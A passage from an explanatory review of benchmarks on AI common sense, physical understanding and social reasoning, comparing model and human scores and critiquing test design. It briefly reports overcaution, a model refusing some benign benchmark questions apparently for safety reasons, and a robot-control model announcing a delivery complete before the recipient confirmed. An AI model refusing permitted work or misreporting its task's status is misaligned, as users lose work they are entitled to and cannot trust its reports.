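The table lists the top five models, some lower-ranked ones, and two older models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Kelly and colleagues tested for reference.

| | One attempt | Four in a row (pass^4) | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
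| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 79.2% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.6% | 73.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Some of the failures were refusals rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to respond on 1.6% of its attempts, apparently for safety reasons, and its family score would have been about four points higher if it had answered those correctly.

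All 18 models scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, which requires only one right answer in 16 attempts, four at each of a family's four prompts. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks but use it inconsistently. But a model can score 100% without ever solving some of the prompts, as long as it solves one in each family. For GPT-6.2 Astra, allowing four attempts at a prompt instead of one raises the score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Most of its remaining mistakes come from about 11 of the 544 prompts, which it fails nearly every time.

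Different models also tend to fail the same prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered it incorrectly in 78 of 108 attempts, but gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three prompts combined. Kelly's group had checked this family and found nothing wrong with it. But the four human raters had answered only the seeds, so nobody knows how many people would have got that variant right.

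The raters were right 90.8% of the time on the seeds in the final benchmark. The top models made fewer mistakes than the raters, on questions the group had selected because earlier models got them wrong and most of the raters got them right. A family score of 85.8% doesn't show that people are more consistent, because someone with a 90.8% chance of getting each of four prompts right would get all four right about 68% of the time. The significance of these comparisons depends on the choice of human baseline.

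People and models also found different kinds of questions easy. The raters did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. When a question asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four raters named a real treaty.

These results are more informative about easy questions in general than about common sense. Only nine of the 136 families test everyday physics, cause and effect, or implied meaning. Many of the others involve counting, reading or following rules. Errors in interpreting pictures make up 73% of the wrong answers. In the failures most like the car-wash mistake, a model answers the familiar version of a question and misses a changed detail, or accepts a false premise. These failures make up about 8% of the wrong answers and less than 1% of all attempts. An AI model sorted the mistakes into these types, so the shares are approximate.

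### Whether longer reasoning helps

Kelly and colleagues also ran the models with less reasoning. This table compares the models' family pass^4 scores at low reasoning effort and at the highest setting tested.

| | Low effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% | 67.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65.5% | 73.7% |
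| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% | 85.8% |

Some reasoning is better than none, but more doesn't always help. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% without reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. Gemini 4 Neon already wrote an average of 787 tokens of reasoning per answer at low effort, and writing 9,852 didn't raise its score. Gemini 4 Carbon wrote only 29 tokens at low effort, which may be why it had more to gain from extra reasoning.

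Reasoning helped most where a model had to follow a procedure. Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on arithmetic and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on pictures. Averaged over the 18 models, scores rose 13.8 points on commonsense and physical reasoning and 10.7 points on implied meaning. These gains are encouraging, but the first average is based on only four families and the second on only three.

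In *BrainBench*, extended thinking raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points each. Tang reports large differences between categories, including a drop of 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on physics questions, and suggests that models can overthink. But each category has only five questions, each run three times. That drop is therefore four more wrong answers out of 15, too few to establish that extended thinking lowered accuracy.

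There is better evidence that training for reasoning can have a downside. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, October 2026) studied inferences on which everyday judgement and textbook logic disagree. Each of the 200 test items requires the model to determine whether a conclusion follows.

| Inference | Everyday judgement | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|
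| It is raining, and rain makes the ground wet, so the ground is wet | Yes | Yes |
| 2 + 2 isn't 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | No | Yes |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | No | Yes |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Yes | No |
| It is raining, so it is raining and cold | No | No |

The second inference is valid in classical logic because an "if" sentence with a false first part always counts as true. Hardly anyone reasons that way outside formal logic.

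The four reasoning models in the study were nearly perfect when the two standards agreed, but did much worse when the standards differed. On items like the one about the blue car, they almost never gave the everyday answer. Models not trained for reasoning often did better than the reasoning models when prompted to think step by step, even when both had started from the same base model.

The study suggests that reasoning training can change how a model interprets a question. It doesn't show that thinking for longer makes answers worse, since those models also wrote out their reasoning. Answering "yes" about the blue car isn't a mistake if the question is about formal logic, and the basic prompt didn't specify which standard to use.

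Ozeki and colleagues tried to settle this by telling the models to judge by plausibility, relevance and common sense. They measured the effect on the items where the standards disagree:

formalist bias = share of answers that match formal logic − share that match everyday judgement

A model whose answers always match everyday judgement has a bias of −1. With the new instructions, every model's bias moved towards −1, but none fell below about −0.65, and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models stayed close to zero. Ambiguity therefore explains only part of the result. All seven were open models well behind the leaders of late 2026, so newer models may do better.

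### Choosing questions because models fail them

SimpleBench, BrainBench and Humanity's First Exam all consist of questions that their makers expected or required models to fail. Choosing questions this way distorts the trend in two opposite ways.

In step 2, Kelly's group threw out every question that all five models answered correctly on all four attempts, which makes failures look more common than they are. GPT-5.5's 84.5% is its score on the remaining questions, and its score on an ordinary sample of easy questions would almost certainly be higher. Whenever models do well on one set of questions, researchers can collect the remaining failures into a new set, on which scores start low again. A series of such benchmarks could make it seem that nothing has improved, even if mistakes were becoming very rare.

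Building a benchmark from questions that one model fails can also make later models seem better when they aren't. Suppose two equally good models each always fail 100 out of 1,000 easy questions, with only ten of those questions in common. A tester builds a benchmark from the 100 questions that the first model fails. The first model scores 0% on it and the second scores 90%. If the second model came out later, this would look like an enormous advance.

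In Humanity's First Exam, the effect is weaker because a question qualified if any model on the panel failed it once. But it could still explain part of the rise from GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, to GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't. GPT-5.6 Sol also wasn't on the panel, and it scored 87.2% on single attempts, compared with 96.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

The fairest comparisons are between models that came out after Kelly's group had finished writing the questions. Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 14.3% of single attempts and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 6.6%. GPT-6 Astra failed on 3.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra on 2.2%. Selection can't easily explain these improvements, since none of the four models was used to choose the prompts that went into the families. However, the group used answers from some of the models it evaluated to check for faulty questions and decide which variants to drop, so selection could still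 have affected these comparisons somewhat.

Selecting questions that models fail also selects bad questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. Of the 251 families that passed the human check, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 (46%) for problems with the prompts, answers or grading. As models improve, any bad questions that remain make up a growing share of their apparent failures. GPT-6.2 Astra consistently fails only about 11 prompts, so three or four bad ones would account for about a third of those failures.

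A less biased test would draw everyday questions at random and put the same ones to each new generation of models. It would need a very large sample, because the leading models would get nearly all of them right. Tracking how many questions testers try before they find a failure would take less effort, but Kelly and colleagues don't report how many questions they discarded because every model on the panel got them right.

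## Whether models understand the physical world

If Yann LeCun is right that text can't replace watching and handling things, language models should do worst in physical situations. Some results fit this prediction. In Humanity's First Exam, misread pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But understanding the physical world can mean answering written questions about objects, judging what is happening in a picture or video, or acting in a real or simulated place, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

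The leading models train on images as well as text, so their successes can't show how much a model could learn about the physical world from text alone. When they fail, it is on things they haven't yet learned from text and images combined.

### Written questions from around the world

Physical IQA, the 2019 benchmark about how to achieve everyday goals, is in English. *Global PIQA* (2025) extends its format to 141 languages and dialects, with help from more than 350 researchers in over 65 countries. Contributors wrote most of the questions directly in their own languages. One group spent a month adapting sentences that family and friends had said. The organisers asked for questions that concerned an object's physical properties and were easy for an average native speaker, each with a prompt, a right solution and a wrong one. Many contributors sent questions that weren't strictly physical,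 so the organisers widened the scope to common sense in general. The final benchmark has 100 questions per language, and about 60% of all the questions involve local foods, customs or other regional knowledge.

A second set has 103 questions that avoid local customs. Two English speakers wrote them, an AI model translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. At least 25 of the languages use the same verb for sugar melting and sugar dissolving, so the organisers dropped a question that depended on the difference.

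Some of the best commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over 90% on both sets. The table gives the best score by any model in six African languages where models did badly on at least one set.

| Language | Translated questions (chance 25%) | Local questions (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% |
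| Idoma | 37% | 75% |
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% |

The low scores on translated questions are weak evidence about models' physical knowledge. A model that can answer a question about stacking objects in English still has that knowledge when the question is in Ekpeye, so it probably fails because it reads Ekpeye poorly. Models read Lingala and Malagasy well but seem to lack local knowledge. However, the local questions may also be harder, and with 100 questions the margin of error is about nine points.

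In languages with plenty of text, the leading models can answer most written questions about everyday objects. But whoever writes such a question has already noticed the relevant objects and described them, whereas a person in a kitchen has to notice them without help.

### What a picture implies

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested models on 288 pictures and 234 video clips. The questions ask about things that a scene implies without showing them directly. Two of them work like this:

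- A photograph shows a long shelf of law books, some of them leaning. Would two more white books fit? They would, because pushing the leaning books upright makes room. According to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered no on each of three attempts. (Elorian, an AI company, built the benchmark with the data company Scale AI.)
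- A photograph shows a stop sign in front of a Wal-Mart. If the "T" in the shop's name fell straight down, would it land on the stop sign? GPT-6 Astra answered yes, because the two line up in the photograph. In fact the "T" isn't above the stop sign.

Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and 522 survived three rounds of review. Reviewers rejected questions that could be settled by looking more closely at the picture, that required expertise, or on which they didn't all agree. The procedure did not filter out questions that models could answer, so failures here are better evidence of models' weaknesses than failures on Humanity's First Exam, whose makers kept only questions that some model had failed.

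Models answered in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 graded the answers against a human-written list of required points. Two other AI graders agreed with its verdicts more than 95% of the time. The score for Gemini 4 Argon comes from an October 2026 leaderboard by Scale Labs, and the other scores come from the paper.

| | All questions | Physical and spatial | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
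| Gemini 4 Argon | 55.4% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 53.6% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | 45.8% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 44.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8% | 41.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra without the picture or video | 6.6% | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The human score comes from 20 annotators and is probably somewhat high, because reviewers had removed questions on which people disagreed. Some social questions also look debatable, such as who in a meeting is paying the least attention, and Guo and colleagues treat results on motives and beliefs as agreement with the annotators rather than as truth. Physical questions usually have clearer answers, and GPT-6 Astra still scores 41 points below people on them.

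Results on other spatial tests are more mixed. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* described the geometric reasoning of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 as on a par with that of young children. By October, Gemini 4 Carbon had tied the human score of 0.586 on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a test of drawing an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. A score of 0 is random and 1 is perfect, so people find this task hard too. Models remain far behind people on spatial tasks that people find easy.

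### Surprise at impossible events

Babies can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists show them events and time how long they look. If a baby looks longer when a toy passes through a wall than when the wall stops it, the baby apparently expected the wall to stop the toy. Researchers call this the violation-of-expectation method.

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, adapted it for AI models. Their benchmark has 1,416 computer-generated videos in groups of four. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path:

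| | The ball changes direction | The ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| A brick is in the way | Possible | Impossible |
| The path is clear | Impossible | Possible |

Each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by learning that balls usually roll straight or that scenes with bricks are usually impossible. Other groups of scenes test whether objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, and move along unbroken paths. In each group, something blocks the view of the key moment, or the camera turns away from it.

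Bordes and colleagues asked language models whether each video was plausible. For models that predict video, they measured surprise as prediction error, which is the difference between what the model predicts after being shown part of a video and what happens next. If the error is 0.3 when the ball bounces off the brick and 0.8 when it goes through, the model gets that pair right because its error is higher for the impossible event.

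Three people rated each video, and the human score is their majority vote. The last column gives scores on IntPhys, an older benchmark with simpler scenes.

| | Type of model | IntPhys 2, main videos | IntPhys 2, held-out videos | IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predicts embeddings | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| V-JEPA | Predicts embeddings | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
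| Cosmos | Generates video | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Fills in missing pixels | 53.8% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | Language model | 53.8% | 53.2% | – |

Every model scored close to chance (50%) on IntPhys 2. The main scores slightly overstate typical performance because they come from each model's best run.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do. The closest recent evidence is the video half of Humanity's Sixth Sense, where GPT-6 Astra scored 51.1% and people scored 91.9%. Its questions cover much more than impossible events, but the results suggest that video remains difficult for models. Of the 25 models in that study, 23 did worse on video than on pictures.

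### Language models against models trained on video

The best result for LeCun's side is on the IntPhys benchmark, where V-JEPA, which learned by predicting video, scored 98.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.4%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because V-JEPA apparently had to choose the more surprising of two matched videos, while Gemini judged one video at a time. Even so, V-JEPA learned without labels or text that objects don't vanish behind a screen, while Gemini, which was trained on both text and images, couldn't reliably spot when they did.

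The advantage disappeared in more realistic scenes. On the held-out videos of IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2 led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error of about five points for each. Bordes and colleagues think memory is one reason, because objects in IntPhys 2 stay out of view for longer and the video models process only a short stretch of video at a time. If so, these models had learned some physics but couldn't keep a scene in memory long enough to apply it.

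V-JEPA 2 does better at recognising ordinary events. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it named the action in short clips correctly 77.3% of the time, and that its five guesses about what a person in a kitchen would do next included the right one about 40% of the time. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that, after further training on only 62 hours of robot video, the model could also plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in unfamiliar places. However, someone had to supply the intermediate goals.

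The two approaches can be combined. Researchers have connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about video, so the language model gets its visual information from a network trained the way LeCun recommends.

### Passing the butter

Robots provide a more practical test. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) gave language models control of a small wheeled robot in an indoor space laid out as a home, and asked them to deliver butter. The models chose actions such as driving forward, taking a photograph, going to a point on a map or messaging a person. Conventional software handled the motors, so the models only had to decide what to do. Three people did the same tasks remotely with the same tools, without knowing the layout or the tasks in advance.

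| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the door | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 100% | 40% | 43% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 67% | 20% | 10% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 100% | 40% | 20% |
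| Do the whole delivery | 100% | 40% | 27% |
| **Average** | **95%** | **40%** | **27%** |

Each model attempted each task only five times, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance. Two of the hardest tasks were about people rather than objects. For example, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove back to its charger six seconds later. The route-planning failures were more clearly physical, because models repeatedly picked points in a straight line towards the kitchen, ignoring the walls.

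All six models date from 2025, and later tests with other robots suggest rapid progress. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog to do four tasks in under ten minutes. The faster of two human teams had taken three hours with help from an older Claude model. The tasks mostly involved connecting sensors and writing code. Claude failed to program the dog to nudge a beach ball home under control. The human volunteers couldn't program this either, although people could do it with a handheld controller.

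Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by November 2026, general language models ranked first and second in an index of robot control, ahead of every specialised system. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time had risen from 25% to 43% in three months, though most tasks with real robots remained unsolved. The ranking counts against the prediction that language models would fall behind specialised systems on physical tasks, but it isn't a direct comparison with V-JEPA 2.

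### Failures of perception and failures of reasoning

A model that gives a wrong answer about a scene may have misread the scene or drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. Guo and colleagues tried to separate these causes by having Claude Opus 5 label the main cause of 8,573 wrong answers. It attributed 53% to misreading something visible, 41% to missing or misreading something the scene only implied, and 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts.

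The 5% is probably too low. Claude saw the question, the official answer and the model's answer, but not the picture. A short answer that the shelf has too little space rarely shows whether the model misjudged the gaps or saw them but didn't consider straightening the books.

A second experiment is more convincing because it changed what the models could do. Guo and colleagues gave four models tools for tasks such as cropping and enlarging an image. If a model fails because it misses details in the image, the tools should help.

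| Cause of the wrong answer | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the decisive clue | 154 | 110 |
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Took things that overlap in the image to be lined up in space | 102 | 101 |
| Misjudged a line of sight | 22 | 27 |

Looking at the image again fixed many errors, but not those about depth, such as the falling "T". Enlarging a flat image doesn't show how far apart two things are. Some of the improvement may have come from extra reasoning, since the two Claude models used at least 12 times as many reasoning tokens with the tools. Even with tools, the best score was 59.3%.

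*Perception First* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by adding reasoning instead of better views. On questions about what videos imply, every added reasoning method lowered the score. A prompt meant to help with depth caused a 5.8-point drop by overriding what the model had already perceived correctly. Depth was among the hardest categories, which matches the results of Humanity's Sixth Sense. Social questions were nearly solved, whereas they were the weakest area for most models in Humanity's Sixth Sense.

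Models can also neglect what they see because they already know a plausible answer. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for numerical answers about moving objects in videos and found that the models relied more on memorised knowledge than on the video. For example, a model could give a typical speed for a car without measuring the one on screen.

The leading models can reason very well about situations that are easy to describe exactly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in unfamiliar abstract games. It worked out each game's rules and wrote them down as compact logical statements. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't form a world model. However, a physical setting such as a kitchen doesn't come with a game's exact rules and positions, so it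 has to be turned into a description before a model can reason about it in this way.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. Each model faced every situation both as a written scenario and while controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but as robots they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The written version states that there is a toddler and a knife, but a model controlling the robot has to notice both. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate is weak evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use.

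## Whether a machine can be better than people at common sense

Common sense is supposed to be what nearly everyone has, and nobody is the world champion at knowing that dropped glasses break. But people often fall short of it in everyday life, and a machine could do better in at least three ways:

- It could make fewer slips. Many people got the car-wash question wrong, though most would surely have noticed the mistake if someone had asked how the car would get there. A machine that avoided such slips would be more reliable than people without knowing anything they don't.
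- It could be better at predicting what people think. People know whether they would mind someone singing on a bus, but they may misjudge how many others would.
- It could have truer beliefs about everyday matters. Many people expect a heavy ball to fall much faster than a light one of the same size, and they are wrong.

A machine with truer beliefs than most people will sometimes disagree with them, and it will lose points for this on a test that defines common sense as agreeing with most people. Someone could reply that a belief most people lack isn't common sense, even if it's true. Brachman and Levesque's definition avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether everyday knowledge helps to achieve ordinary goals, not on how many people share it.

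People also agree on less than the term "common sense" suggests. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) studied how 2,046 people judged 4,407 statements and looked for groups of people who all agreed on the same set of statements. Most such groups contained few people or covered few statements, according to *commonsensicality a novel approach to thinking about common sense and measuring it*, an article by their research group, CSSLab. Agreement was highest on plain facts about the physical world. The group sizes are approximate because each person rated only 50 statements and a trained model predicted the rest.

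### Why agreement with people can hide ability

Most commonsense benchmarks get their official answers from people. Suppose the people who set the answers to a 1,000-question test shared a mistake on 50 questions, so that 5% of the official answers are wrong. Four imaginary models would score as follows:

| | Truly right | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 95% |
| Makes 20 mistakes, all on questions with correct official answers | 98% | 93% |
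| Shares all 50 of the people's mistakes and makes no others | 95% | 100% |
| Shares all 50 and makes 20 others | 93% | 98% |

The flawless model ranks third. A model can score above 95% here only by repeating some of the people's mistakes, so such a score can't be evidence of superhuman ability. Asking more people cancels out random mistakes, but not the ones most people make.

Real benchmarks have this problem. If the 3.7% of HellaSwag's official answers that Claude judged wrong really are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 96%, barely above the human baseline of 95.6%.

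Human answers can still show that a model is better than a typical person. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives an upper limit on people's accuracy and a lower limit on a model's accuracy.

The limit on people comes from how often they agree with one another. Two people who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that one person being right never makes another less likely to be right. In that case:

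average accuracy of people ≤ √(average agreement between pairs of people)

For example, if two equally accurate people agree on 81% of questions, each is right at most 90% of the time.

The limit on the model comes from how often it matches the majority answer:

accuracy of the model ≥ its agreement with the majority answer

A model's accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the majority if, on questions where the majority is wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. A model that matched the majority on 92% of the questions would then be at least 92% accurate, and so more accurate than either of the two people.

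Xu and colleagues applied the method to a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with five human answers per question. The average person could be at most 90.4% accurate, and the best model matched the combined human answers 91.9% of the time. On a test that sorted the sentiment of sentences into five levels, no model exceeded the upper limit for the average person's accuracy.

The assumption about the model is doubtful for common sense, because a model trained on human text may have learned popular mistakes. Xu and colleagues checked the assumption on pictures of coloured shapes, where counting gives the right answer. Their image models were trained on computer-generated pictures, so they had little chance to pick up human misconceptions. The method also can't show that a model is better than the majority, since the majority's answers define a perfect score.

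To get past this limit, testers need answers that don't depend on the raters' opinions. They can settle a physical question, such as whether a hair net on a vacuum cleaner will catch a lost earring, by trying it. They can settle a question about what people think with a survey, and any single person can get the answer wrong.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They surveyed 555 people in the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They treated each scenario's average rating as the right answer.

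The models had a different task, which was to estimate the average rating that Americans would give, using up to two decimals. Strimling and colleagues asked each model five times per scenario and averaged the replies. They then compared how far each model and each person typically was from the average human rating.

| | Average error | People it beat | People it beat when its answers were rounded |
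|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5's ratings were closer to the average than any of the 555 people's, and closer than 553 of them when it was limited to whole numbers, as they were. This is strong evidence that models can learn unwritten rules of behaviour from text, since few people write down how acceptable it is to hum or mumble in each kind of place.

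It is weaker evidence that models understand these rules better than people do, because the people weren't trying to predict the average. Suppose half of all people rate a behaviour 9 and the other half rate it 5. The average is 7, so everyone who gives an honest opinion has an error of 2, while a model that answers 7 has an error of 0. The people may know that opinion is divided, but they weren't asked about that.

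Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison, arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what society accepts, not what they personally prefer. This is plausible for fighting in church but less so for kissing at the cinema, where people's own tastes probably affect their ratings. The researchers suggest that future studies ask people to predict the average too.

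The models also made some large errors. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people gave it 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people imagined a congregation reading hymns and prayers. All four models underrated mumbling at the cinema by at least two points, perhaps because mumbling generally sounds rude but is the most considerate way to talk during a film. When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to do the same, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. Combining several models would therefore remove only some of the errors.

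### Agreeing with the majority

A study with a different design put most models below the typical person. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, tested 35 models on the 4,407 statements from Whiting and Watts's research. For each statement, people and models answered the same two questions:

- Do you agree with this statement?
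- Do you think most people would agree with it?

On average, 23 people rated each statement, and the majority's opinion served as the right answer to both questions. The score combines how often someone shares the majority's opinion with how often they predict it correctly:

score = √(share of own opinions that match the majority × share of predictions that match it)

GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 71.9% of the statements and predicted the majority's opinion on 79.6%, which gives a score of 75.7%.

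| | Agrees with the majority | Predicts the majority | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 78.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.2% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Median person | – | – | 79.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% |

Nguyen and colleagues also compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of people, and Claude 3 Opus beat about a third.

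People had a small advantage because their own opinions counted toward the majority. When Nguyen and colleagues counted the model's opinion as one more vote, GPT-5's score rose to 77.0% and the models' ranking barely changed.

The content of the statements matters more. Some are obvious facts, such as "A ball is round." But 709 are aphorisms from books and 668 come from political campaign emails, including one that recommends signing up for a mailing list. On the claim that 80% of success is showing up, 12 of 21 people agreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed, but correctly predicted that most people would agree. Disagreeing lowered the scores of the model and the nine people who also disagreed, though none of them had shown a lack of common sense. Almost all the models scored significantly higher on statements of fact and on statements about the physical world.

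When a statement divides people almost evenly, a different group of 23 people might well have produced a different majority. Mistral-7B also scored almost five points higher than GPT-5, a much more capable model. This suggests that the score partly reflects something other than ability, such as how readily a model agrees with a doubtful claim.

The models had to start their answers with "yes" or "no", and GPT-5 was prompted not to include any reasoning. GPT-5, from August 2025, was the newest model in the study, so the results provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

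### How both results can be true

The two studies asked different things of the models, and only Nguyen and colleagues asked the same things of people.

| | Strimling and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Manners in 555 everyday scenarios | 4,407 statements, including facts, sayings and political claims |
| Models' task | Predict the average rating | Give an opinion and predict the majority's |
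| People's task | Give an opinion | Give an opinion and predict the majority's |
| Right answer | The average on a ten-point scale | The majority's yes or no |
| Result | All four models beat at least 96% of people | 25 of 35 models fell below the median person |

Both studies tested GPT-5. It did very well when its predictions competed with people's opinions, but worse than the median person when half of its score depended on sharing the majority's opinions.

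The fairest comparison uses only the predictions from Nguyen and colleagues' study, because people and models did the same task. People usually did about equally well on the two questions, so the typical person probably predicted the majority's opinion about 79% of the time. GPT-5 was right 79.6% of the time, which is roughly average, and the best model was right 84.0% of the time. Models may therefore be somewhat better than most people at predicting what others think, but probably not by as much as Strimling's percentages suggest. A firmer answer would require asking people to predict the average ratings of the 555 scenarios.

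Neither study tests whether models have truer beliefs than people. GPT-5 correctly predicted the majority's opinion more often than it shared that opinion, so it sometimes disagreed with most people while correctly predicting what they thought. It may have been right on some of those statements, but the scoring counted every disagreement against it.

### Working out what someone else believes

Predicting one person's beliefs is a different skill from predicting survey results. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others theory of mind. The classic test is a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? The right answer is the basket, and children begin to get such questions right at about age four. Because the answer follows from the story and not from majority opinion, such a test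 can show whether a machine makes fewer mistakes than people.

In early studies, GPT-3 passed tests like this one, and some researchers took this as a sign that theory of mind was emerging in language models. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories, GPT-3 failed. For instance, if the containers are made of glass, Sally can see where the marble is when she comes back, so the usual answer is wrong.

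GPT-4 did better, but how it compared with people depended on the test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which it matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony, and another in which it was about ten points below people on every task. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy was slightly above chance on stories found by a program that searched for difficult ones.

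Newer models are harder to mislead. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new questions based on Ullman's changes because the published questions might be in the models' training data. Models trained to reason before answering coped better with changes to the stories and the prompts. De Haan and colleagues think these models are more reliable at finding the right answer, not that they have a new way of reasoning about minds.

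GPT-5 also avoids a mistake that adults make. When people know where an object really is, they tend to overestimate the chance that someone who doesn't know will look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave about a 100% chance that the character would look where they believed the object was, and a 0% chance that they would look in its real location. The human results came from a 2007 study. This looks like a clear case of a machine making fewer mistakes than people, though near-certainty may also be a mistake, because people sometimes forget where they put things.

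Games test whether a player can use such reasoning, not just answer questions about it. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play two games against computer opponents:

- In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer's program anticipated how the player would react to its choices. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 people. GPT-4.1 did much worse than people, but it matched them when the prompt told it to predict the opponent's choice first.
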